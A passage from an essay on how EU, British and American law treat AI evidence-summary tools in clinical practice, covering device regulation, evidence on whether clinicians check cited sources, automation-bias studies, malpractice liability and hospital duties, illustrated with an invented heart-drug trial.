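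The high-risk duties do not apply to summary tools yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In the Commission's original proposal, the later date was for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

EU device law may also change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 16 December 2025, aims to simplify the device rules and reduce the burden on manufacturers. The present Rule 11 stands unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal.

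### Great Britain

Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still follow the directives that the EU has replaced, including the one at issue in *Brain Products*, so the manufacturer's stated purpose is decisive in Great Britain too. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applied this principle to language models in a 2023 blog post. It said that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a device if the developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model adapted or directed to medical purposes is likely to be one.

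The older rules in Great Britain have no equivalent of Rule 11, so a developer can often place decision support software in class I and certify it without outside review, even though the same tool may need a notified body's review in the EU. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

A CE-marked tool can also enter the British market directly. iatroX reports that, until 30 June 2030, Great Britain will accept devices that comply with the EU regulation if the manufacturer registers them with the MHRA. It adds that the agency consulted in February 2026 on accepting CE marks indefinitely. Since June 2025, these products have had to meet stricter British rules on monitoring devices after sale. A CE mark does not establish that a tool's answers match British guidelines, as iatroX notes.

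The MHRA is still working out its approach to AI. In December 2024 it chose five technologies for the AI Airlock, a pilot scheme to learn how best to regulate AI devices for the National Health Service (NHS), according to BioWorld. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

The NHS in England has its own safety standards, which apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify and reduce clinical hazards, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that deploys the software. A hospital could record "the summary omits a trial's exclusions" as a hazard and decide how to deal with it. But if a doctor uses a chatbot on her own phone, no hospital has deployed it, and this check may never happen.

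### The kidney patient in Europe

In the invented heart drug trial, researchers excluded people with severe kidney disease, and the tool's summary omits this. Suppose a clinician in the EU asks only whether drugs of this class prevent heart attacks. If the manufacturer offers the tool purely for reading the literature, it is probably not a device, the same result as under American law. If the manufacturer promotes the same text box for treatment decisions, the tool is a device even when the question is general. American law would treat each function separately.

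The two systems differ most when the clinician adds that her patient is 70 and has severe kidney disease. An American developer can stay outside device law if the tool ranks several options and makes the evidence for them easy to check. In the EU, those features make the tool safer, but it is still a device if its manufacturer intends it for such questions. Under the coordination group's table, ranking the options would put the tool in class IIa. A direct instruction to start the drug could move it to IIb if the patient's heart disease counts as serious.

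In the emergency case, where a patient on the drug arrives with dangerously high potassium, a tool intended to specify what the doctor should give first is a medical device in both the United States and the EU. The urgency is part of why it counts as a device under US law, while in the EU it mainly raises the device's class, probably to III.

If the tool had been regulated as a medical device, it could still have omitted the exclusion, but its manufacturer would have had to consider such omissions in advance, since they are a foreseeable hazard of summarising trials, and to report a serious injury once it learned that the tool might have contributed. The maker of an exempt American tool has neither duty under device law. A European manufacturer can also avoid both duties by consistently presenting its product as a literature tool, even if doctors paste in patients' details every day.

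## Whether clinicians can check what the tool tells them

American law exempts a summary tool from device regulation partly because a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. In Europe, a manufacturer can stay outside device law by offering its tool purely as a way to read the literature. Both approaches make the clinician the main safeguard against a misleading summary, and so do developers' disclaimers. The reasoning is that the clinician can check the summary, so she should answer for it if it is wrong. This argument has four premises:

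1. The tool shows the basis for its claims.
2. The clinician has the access, time and skill to examine that basis.
3. Clinicians do examine it.
4. Examining it reveals scope errors.

### What the tool shows

Consider a tool that summarizes the invented heart drug trial, which excluded people with severe kidney disease. A link to the trial report shows the clinician that the report exists, and a quotation from the results lets her check the heart attack rates. If her patient's kidneys are failing, she also needs the tool to state, beside its claim, who took part in the trial and who was excluded.

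Tools now do well at providing real references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims.

Some users want more than a link. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), six of the people who tried AI summaries in a specialised academic search engine suggested adding details such as the date, place, population and design of the studies. They were not choosing treatments, but a population label would help a clinician at least as much.

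### Access, time and skill

In its examples of exempt software that relies on clinical studies, the FDA expects the clinician to have "sufficient time and training to assess the clinical studies". That is a lot to expect for a summary with many references. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) estimates that it takes about two to five minutes to find a paper from its author and year and confirm that it supports a claim. The answers that Lotan and colleagues examined had 33 references on average, so checking them all at that rate would take between one and nearly three hours.

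A link to each reference saves some time, and a sensible clinician would check only the one or two references that matter most to her decision. Checking them might still take up to ten minutes of a fifteen-minute appointment. Finding out which patients a trial excluded can take even longer, because the full criteria may be in a supplement or a separate protocol.

The clinician also needs access to the full article. If it is behind a paywall, she may see only the abstract, which often leaves out details of who could take part in the study. Doximity (2026) lists full PDF access to more than 2,000 medical journals among the reasons physicians gave for preferring its AI tool, DoxGPT. This is a vendor's marketing, but it suggests that clinicians can't assume they will have access.

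Clinicians can also check an answer against what they already know. For *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 American generalist physicians who had used ChatGPT-4 on three mock cases. The physicians said they filtered its output through their own knowledge and experience, and their trust in an answer depended on how well they knew the subject.

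Checking works best in the clinician's own field, but many of the questions clinicians send to OpenEvidence fall outside it. Trainee general practitioners in Germany described a similar problem in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. They said the breadth of general practice and the lack of colleagues to consult made language models more useful, but also made doctors more likely to accept suggestions without enough checking.

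Medical librarians are trained to assess sources and searches, but OpenEvidence requires American users to verify that they are health professionals. The University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki quotes the librarian Michelle Kraft, who says she is locked out, so she can't assess the tool's sources or search precision, or help clinicians get the full text of its citations. Martyniuk and McNeil were able to test the tool for their review for Canadian health librarians, so the exclusion is not complete. Still, the hospital staff best qualified to check the tool may not have access to it, even where doctors use it every day.

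### How often people open the sources

In a survey reported in Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% of clinicians said they verify AI output, largely by consulting databases such as UpToDate and PubMed or by clicking on source links. But 73% were somewhat or very confident that they could judge an answer's validity without an outside source. Wolters Kluwer publishes UpToDate, so it benefits if clinicians verify answers there.

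Survey results are mixed on how often trainees check the output of generative AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training* reports that 67% of the students and residents who used generative AI said they compared its output with validated sources most of the time or always. *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* found that many students double-checked or edited ChatGPT's responses half the time or less.

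Studies that record behaviour find much less checking than studies that ask people about it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on each of several chatbots. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's automatic summary, led to a click on a source it cited.

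Neither study was about clinicians, who have more reason to check citations when a patient's treatment depends on the answer. Comparable data for clinical tools are hard to find. Developers could presumably count how often clinicians open a citation, and publishing that figure would be more useful than another survey.

It seems fair to blame a clinician who could easily have caught an error but didn't look, even if few other clinicians look either. But if hardly anyone looks, the ability to check does little to protect patients, and the developer can predict this when it designs the tool.

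### Whether checking catches scope errors

Suppose the clinician in the heart drug case does open the trial report. The drug, the percentages and the two-year period all match the summary, so she reasonably concludes that the summary is accurate. Nothing in the summary prompts her to read the eligibility criteria, where she would find the exclusion it omitted. A clinician who already suspected that the drug was risky for patients with failing kidneys might read them, but she would need the warning least.

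Some scope errors are easier to catch. A careful reader who compares the summary with the abstract can spot that "may reduce" has become "reduces", or that a time limit has disappeared. The fourth premise therefore holds for some scope errors but is weakest for exclusions that appear only deep in the report.

The best evidence on what happens when physicians read the cited passages comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built a retrieval tool called CORA and tested it with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages and judged whether each passage supported that answer. Physicians could then keep or change their original answers.

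With CORA, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Their judgments of the citations also helped indicate whether CORA was right. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The danger was that a citation sometimes seemed to support a wrong answer.

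| Situation | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

In the study, when physicians thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had read the passages because the study required it, and the software had highlighted the relevant sentences. In practice, most clinicians would check less carefully, although they would also see the name of each source, which the researchers withheld.

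The sample is small, with only 48 decisions in the bottom row. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its citations generously. The errors were wrong answers to exam-style questions, and Chanda and colleagues did not count how many were scope errors. But they describe the underlying problem similarly, as a source that covers the right disease and drug but lacks the specific evidence for the answer.

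Citations can also raise trust when nobody reads them. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an average trust score of 7.55 for answers whose random citations people had checked, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations. The difference was not statistically significant, so random citations did not add trust once people had checked them. Few people checked, and the participants were not physicians.

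### Physicians given wrong advice

The FDA cites only one source for its concern about automation bias in urgent decisions, the 2004 aeronautics paper that Cooley criticised. Newer medical studies provide better evidence.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the most relevant study, a randomised trial in Pakistan. In summer 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases; for the rest, it was unaltered. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

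The physicians scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. They put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Because only half the cases contained errors, the drop in those cases may have been about twice the average. The physicians could consult conventional resources, had more than 12 minutes per case and were free to ignore the advice.

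The trial had errors in half the cases, far more than a good tool would make, and clinicians may trust a tool even more if it is usually right. The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy below baseline. The review adds that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify, so clinicians may be more likely to accept scope errors, which are hard to check.

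Experience helps clinicians catch a tool's errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

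The evidence only partly supports the FDA's claim that urgency increases automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without time pressure. In 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice. These errors were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

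*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted a wrong AI result to the patient's detriment in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). The AI was wrong in 120 of those observations, so pathologists were misled in 10% of the cases where they could have been. The overall rate is low mostly because the AI was rarely wrong.

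*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients. The researchers compared physicians' notes with and without a chatbot's assistance and found no sign that physicians had copied its assessments. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison did not test whether physicians would notice an error.

AI advice can still make physicians better on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which diagnosis improved whether physicians consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. The newer studies support the FDA's general concern, because they show that physicians who benefit from good advice often fail to reject bad advice. But they give little reason for physicians to stop using the tools.

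### Abstracts, textbooks and colleagues

One reply is that clinicians have never checked everything. They read abstracts without the full papers, look up doses in handbooks and ask colleagues. *Resident resource use in clinical settings* surveyed 39 residents at one institution. Of these, 35 said they often used UpToDate and 23 said they often used OpenEvidence, but only five named PubMed, the main index of medical research. Nobody expects these residents to read every trial behind an UpToDate article, so it would be odd to demand it for an AI evidence summary.

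This is a good defence of the clinician, but it weakens the argument that she should answer for the summary because she can check it. Clinicians could rely on textbooks without checking them because authors and editors had already done much of the checking. An AI evidence summary usually reaches the clinician without anyone having read it first. A colleague can say that she isn't sure, or ask about the patient's kidneys before recommending a drug. Some AI tools can also prompt for such details, but a clinician can't assume that they will.

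Clinicians also say they use judgment. The paediatrician Joel Selanikio told Spichak that "it would be crazy" to follow every recommendation OpenEvidence makes for every patient. That judgment protects patients from advice that seems wrong or excessive, but it protects them less from a scope error, which can seem sensible to a doctor who doesn't know the trial.

### Interfaces that make checking easier

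Developers could make scope errors easier to see, but adding an explanation may not be enough. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier study of AI for medical images, in which biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, an improvement that could be due to chance.

A more promising approach is to link each sentence to its source. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a test of this with summaries of invented patient records. When a user clicks on a sentence, the interface opens the original note and highlights the closest match. The 46 clinicians and trainees in the test gave the interface an average usability score of 86 out of 100, and some said it saved them from scrolling through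 whole notes.

The researchers did not test whether users caught more errors. The software scores how similar two sentences are in meaning and labels the match "verified" if the score reaches 0.70. A summary sentence that leaves out a trial's exclusion could still reach that score, so the label might reassure the clinician about a sentence she should question.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an AI's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer omits. In principle, this could reveal that a summary left out a trial's exclusion of patients with kidney disease.

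Martin-Boyle and colleagues had 26 researchers edit AI-written text with PaperTrail and with an interface that had ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less with PaperTrail but did not change significantly more of its text. They liked the idea but found the display cluttered, especially when time was limited. A physician might act on a warning about a patient more readily than these researchers did when editing scholarly text, but the result suggests that making users more sceptical does not ensure that they will correct what they read.

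Chanda and colleagues propose testing other designs, such as telling users when the search found only weak evidence, or showing whether a source proves an answer or only covers the same subject. They also suggest requiring an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. Any such design would also need testing with correct advice, to make sure physicians still accept it.

In the kidney patient's case, the most useful warning would be specific: "This trial excluded people with severe kidney disease, and your patient has it." The tool would show it only when there was a mismatch, so the clinician would not have to search a long list of omissions. To produce it, the tool would need the trial's eligibility criteria and accurate information about the patient. Clinicians might take the absence of a warning as proof that the trial applies, so developers would have to test what happens when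 the tool misses a mismatch.

None of the interfaces in these studies gives such a warning. European law may discourage developers from adding one, because a tool that compares a patient's details with the evidence to guide treatment would normally count as a medical device.

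## What reasonable care requires of clinicians and hospitals

A clinician who acts on a misleading summary is negligent only if a competent clinician would have avoided the mistake. Negligence can be hard to prove when few readers open the sources and many who do would miss an exclusion deep in a trial report.

### The four elements of a malpractice claim

A patient who sues must normally prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. This framework is much the same in the United States and Germany, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

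Suppose a doctor reads the summary of the invented heart drug trial, and the summary doesn't mention that the trial excluded people with severe kidney disease. She prescribes the drug to a 70-year-old man with failing kidneys. His potassium rises until his heart stops, and he survives with brain damage. Duty and harm are easy to prove, but to prove breach he has to show that a competent doctor would have recognised the danger or looked it up.

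Causation depends partly on how much the drug raised the risk. In the earlier example, 3% of such patients have a dangerous rise in potassium without the drug and 9% have one with it. Of every 9 patients who have one while taking the drug, 3 would have had it anyway, so the drug accounts for the other 6, or 67%. Civil courts generally require that causation be more likely than not, so the patient would probably succeed. If the drug only doubled the risk, from 3% to 6%, it would account for exactly 50% of cases, just short of that standard. Other evidence could make up the difference, such as a potassium level that was stable for years and rose after the first doses. The patient would still lose if a careful doctor who knew about the exclusion would have prescribed the drug anyway.

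The same arithmetic protects a doctor who withholds the drug from a patient who later has a heart attack. At a relative risk of 0.75, the drug would have prevented only a quarter of the heart attacks in untreated patients, so the patient can't show that it would probably have prevented his. Some American states let patients recover damages for a lost chance of a better outcome, but others don't. A doctor therefore usually runs a smaller legal risk by wrongly withholding this drug than by wrongly prescribing it.

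### Custom and reasonableness

Breach depends on the standard of care, the level of care the law expects of a competent clinician in the circumstances. American courts traditionally based that standard on professional custom. As Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a physician had to use the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally possess, and expert witnesses told the jury what that standard was. Under this approach, a doctor who didn't read the eligibility criteria of the studies behind a summary followed custom if other doctors seldom read them either.

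Other courts have asked what a reasonable physician would do, even if most physicians do less. The best-known American example is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a woman in her early thirties lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 because the disease is rare at that age. The Washington Supreme Court held her doctors negligent anyway because the test was inexpensive, harmless and reliable. Looking up whether a trial included people with kidney disease also takes little effort for a single patient, but checking every claim in every summary would take much more.

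The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has moved towards a reasonableness standard. It approved a restatement of malpractice law on 21 May 2024 (Practical Neurology, *Updated Medical Malpractice Legal Standards Detailed in New Report*, 2025). The restatement requires doctors to show the competence expected of comparable clinicians in a comparable situation (Epocrates, *Malpractice*, 2025). Customary practice informs this standard but does not determine it (*The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a UNLV law school text).

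A restatement is not law. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect states to adopt it at different times and to different degrees, and warn that many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

Spironolactone shows why the choice of standard matters. After the RALES trial, many American doctors prescribed the drug to patients outside the trial's limits. A doctor sued over one of those prescriptions could have argued that many colleagues did the same. That might have been a good defence under a custom standard, but under the restatement a jury could find that the common practice was itself careless. Doctors who rely on the same popular tool could be in a similar position, because its errors may spread widely enough to look like custom.

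### Guidelines, textbooks and online references in court

Courts commonly let expert witnesses use guidelines to explain the standard of care, but a guideline is not normally conclusive. The restatement would give guidelines more weight, at least for defendants. *A Bridge Too Far* (Stewart and Peck, 2025) objects that section 6(b) of the restatement creates a "safe harbor" for doctors who follow a guideline without letting patients use guidelines against doctors in the same way. Stewart advised on the restatement, and Peck was in its consultative group.

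An AI evidence summary could lead a doctor to think she is protected by the safe harbour for following guidelines when she isn't. Suppose a guideline recommends a heart drug only for people with adequate kidney function, and the summary omits that condition. A doctor who relies on the summary and prescribes the drug to a patient with poor kidney function has not followed the guideline. To claim the protection, she would presumably have to show that the guideline covered her patient.

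The hearsay rule restricts the use of out-of-court statements, including textbooks and journal articles, to prove that what they assert is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for learned treatises. A lawyer may read a passage to the jury if an expert relies on it or is questioned about it on cross-examination, and if an expert or the judge accepts the work as a reliable authority. An UpToDate article, which has named physician authors and dated revisions, can qualify if an expert vouches for it.

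An AI evidence summary is much harder to fit into the learned treatise exception, because no physician wrote it and the tool may answer differently the next day. In *Kace v. Liang* (2015), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a judge should not have admitted pages from the Johns Hopkins and Mayo Clinic websites as learned treatises, because nobody had established that they were reliable authorities. A court would probably be even less willing to admit a summary written by a machine.

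An AI-generated summary does not need to be a medical authority to be used as evidence of what a doctor knew. A patient's lawyer could use an accurate summary to show that the doctor had seen a warning, and the doctor's lawyer could use a misleading one to explain why she had not. Both uses require a saved copy of the summary.

### When the summary is right or wrong

The table covers four cases, because a summary can be right or wrong and the clinician can follow or reject it. In every case, the patient has severe kidney disease and comes to harm. The right summary states the kidney exclusion and advises against the drug for such patients, while the wrong one recommends the drug for all adults with heart disease.

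| Summary | Clinician follows it | Clinician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | She withholds the drug and the patient has a heart attack. The claim is weak. | She prescribes the drug and the patient's potassium rises dangerously. The claim is strong, unless she had a good reason and monitored him closely. |
| Wrong | She prescribes the drug and the patient's potassium rises dangerously. The result depends on whether a competent doctor would have known or checked. | She withholds the drug and the patient has a heart attack. The claim is weak, though she may have to explain why she disagreed. |

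The doctor who followed the wrong summary cannot simply blame the tool. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a review, compares negligent use of a flawed AI recommendation to misreading a diagnostic test, for which physicians and the hospitals that employ them can be sued. But the comparison does not settle when the use is negligent. A kidney specialist should know that a drug that raises potassium is dangerous for this patient, even if a summary recommends it. A family doctor may not know how this drug works, but she should know that kidney disease changes the safety of many drugs, and the official label would probably have warned her. Her defence would be stronger if the summary had made a subtler error, such as overstating how long a benefit lasts.

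Urgency and the wording of the summary also matter. The doctor had more reason to trust a summary that described the drug as safe in kidney disease and cited a real trial than one that never mentioned kidneys. Both would have misled her, but she could have noticed the omission.

A doctor who rejects a correct summary is in the worst position, because a saved copy would show that she had the warning in front of her. *Augmentation or erosion?* advises clinicians to have a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation beyond the fact that the system produced it, and to record that reason. "Patient already on dialysis with daily potassium checks" would count as a reason, but "the tool is often wrong" would not.

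### Experiments with mock jurors

In a jury trial, laypeople decide whether the doctor's conduct was reasonable, and their likely verdict also affects settlements. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues tested how people judge physicians who accept or reject AI advice. About 2,000 American adults each read one version of a case in which a physician treats a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The physician either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version.

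Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023, and with German physicians in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts. The table gives the mean ratings.

| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
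|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups rated the physician lowest for rejecting advice to give standard care. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, giving the standard dose instead gave the physician no clear advantage, and in 2020 it lowered the physician's rating. Tobia and colleagues conclude that malpractice law may encourage doctors to accept AI advice, contrary to what many legal scholars had predicted.

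Tacconelli and colleagues regard their American results as a replication, and the four ratings do fall in the same order. But the penalty for rejecting standard advice was 0.71 points, down from 1.90 in the earlier study. Both studies also excluded many people, mostly for not finishing or for failing comprehension or attention checks. The American analysis covered 1,202 of 2,291 people.

These results probably overstate how well a doctor who follows a scope error would fare in court. In the heart drug case, the summary makes the prescription look like standard care, so both the AI and normal practice seem to support her decision. An expert witness could undermine the appearance of normal practice by explaining that the clinical trial excluded patients like hers, but the participants in these experiments heard no experts. The tool in the experiments was also one that the hospital used routinely,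 and a doctor who consulted a free account on her phone might get less sympathy.

In radiology, mock jurors were more likely to side against doctors who missed something that the AI caught. A study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025 gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient. In the cancer case, 78.7% did so when the AI had flagged the cancer, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

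When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong cut the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. A developer's published error rate could therefore help a doctor in court, but almost no such rates exist for scope errors in summary tools.

A later experiment by researchers at Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied only whether a radiologist read a scan on his own before seeing the AI's result. In the scenario, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the radiologist misses a brain bleed that the AI has flagged, and the patient then receives a clot-dissolving drug that makes the bleeding worse. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's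 result, compared with 53% when he had also read it beforehand. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives a sample of 282.

The second reading changed nothing for the patient, so jurors seem to reward visible diligence as well as good results. A clinician who forms her own view before consulting a summary tool, and notes that view in the record, may benefit in the same way. But a summary contains many claims, whereas a radiologist's alert is usually a yes or no about one scan, so jurors may find it harder to tell which claims a doctor rejected.

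### Whether ignoring a tool could become negligent

*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that using medical AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. That may change. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, which would have received the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

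The argument that reasonable care requires doctors to use an AI tool is easiest to make when the tool clearly outperforms them at a defined task, such as finding a particular abnormality on a scan. Nobody has shown that patients do better when their doctors use summary tools. These tools are popular, but a doctor who has an account may not use the tool for every prescription.

A court would more likely ask whether the doctor should have known the relevant fact than whether she should have opened a particular app. If a drug's label warns against use in severe kidney disease, a doctor who never read the label or any other source would have trouble defending herself, just as she would have before AI tools existed. AI tools could still raise the standard indirectly, because lack of time becomes a weaker excuse when an answer takes 20 seconds to find. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University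 of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that the safest use of AI for now is as "a confirmatory tool rather than a replacement for judgment".

### Claims and complaints so far

No malpractice claim over an AI evidence summary appears to have become public by early December 2026. OpenEvidence and Doximity sued each other in a commercial dispute that involved claims of corporate espionage. They settled in October, as Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. The closest claim over medical advice concerns a patient who used a chatbot himself. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a suit from July 2026 that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

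The lack of public claims is weak evidence that the tools are safe. Malpractice cases take years, most settle, and a patient's lawyer may never learn that the doctor consulted a tool unless the record mentions it. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. The article does not establish that any of those claims involved a literature tool.

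Complaints to British regulators are also few. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, according to the trade journal HSJ. The council closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated two. The nursing regulator received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026.

Doctors' organisations worry that their members will be blamed for other people's mistakes. The Medical Protection Society, which defends British doctors, warns that they could become a "liability sink" for errors made by AI, as Patient Safety Learning reports. In America, Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The American Medical Association asked in November for laws to shield clinicians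 when AI products harm patients.

### What hospitals answer for

Under vicarious liability, a hospital is generally liable for the negligence of employees acting in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. If an employed doctor negligently prescribes the heart drug, the hospital is liable whether she read the summary in its record system or on her own phone. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, and the hospital is usually not liable for their negligence unless the patient reasonably believed they were hospital staff.

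A hospital can also be liable for its own carelessness. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a young man lost his leg after poor treatment of a fracture, and the Supreme Court of Illinois held that the hospital itself could be negligent for failing to supervise his care. Courts in many states have since recognised that hospitals have duties to maintain safe equipment, choose competent staff and have adequate rules. These duties would plausibly cover how a hospital chose and tested a summary tool, what it told staff about the tool's limits, and how it responded to reported errors.

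The difference between an installed tool and a personal account matters mainly for the hospital's direct liability. A hospital chooses the product and decides which data it can read when it connects a tool to its records, but makes neither decision when a doctor uses a personal account. If an installed tool recommended the drug even though the kidney patient's laboratory results were in the record, his lawyer could ask whether anyone had tested the tool on such patients.

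Private use of AI tools by staff is now so common that managers can hardly claim not to know about it. A hospital that knows and gives no guidance could face a claim for poor supervision. If managers know that staff ignore a ban, the ban might even help the patient's case, since it shows that the hospital foresaw the danger. Providing an approved tool, with some training and a way to report errors, seems safer, although it makes the hospital responsible for more.

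NHS England's guidance on AI transcription software warns general practices that they "may still be liable" for negligence claims arising from its use, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. In June 2026 NHS Resolution was still drafting its own guidance on AI liability.

### The duty to look for discriminatory tools

American hospitals have one explicit federal duty concerning decision tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of the regulations, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), requires covered organisations to make "reasonable efforts" first to identify uses of decision tools whose inputs measure any of these traits, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. This duty took effect in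 May 2025.

The rule covers any tool, automated or not, that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that even a paper flowchart for triage counts. An AI summary tool that reads patients' records would therefore count, whether or not the FDA considers it a device. Whether the rule covers a doctor's use of a private account is less clear, because the hospital may not be the one using the tool. But a physician's practice that receives federal money can be covered in its own right.

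The hospital should check whether its tool applies outdated equations. For example, an equation that laboratories widely used until 2021 multiplied a Black patient's estimated kidney function by about 1.16. An estimate of 27, which counts as severe disease, became about 31, just above the usual cut-off of 30. If a tool retrieved an old source and applied that equation, a Black patient with severe kidney disease might seem eligible for a drug that could harm him.

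Most scope errors fall outside the duty to search for tools that use traits such as sex as inputs. If a trial enrolled only men and the summary recommends the drug for everyone, the tool erred by ignoring sex. The general ban on discrimination might still apply, but a patient would have to show more than a misleading summary.

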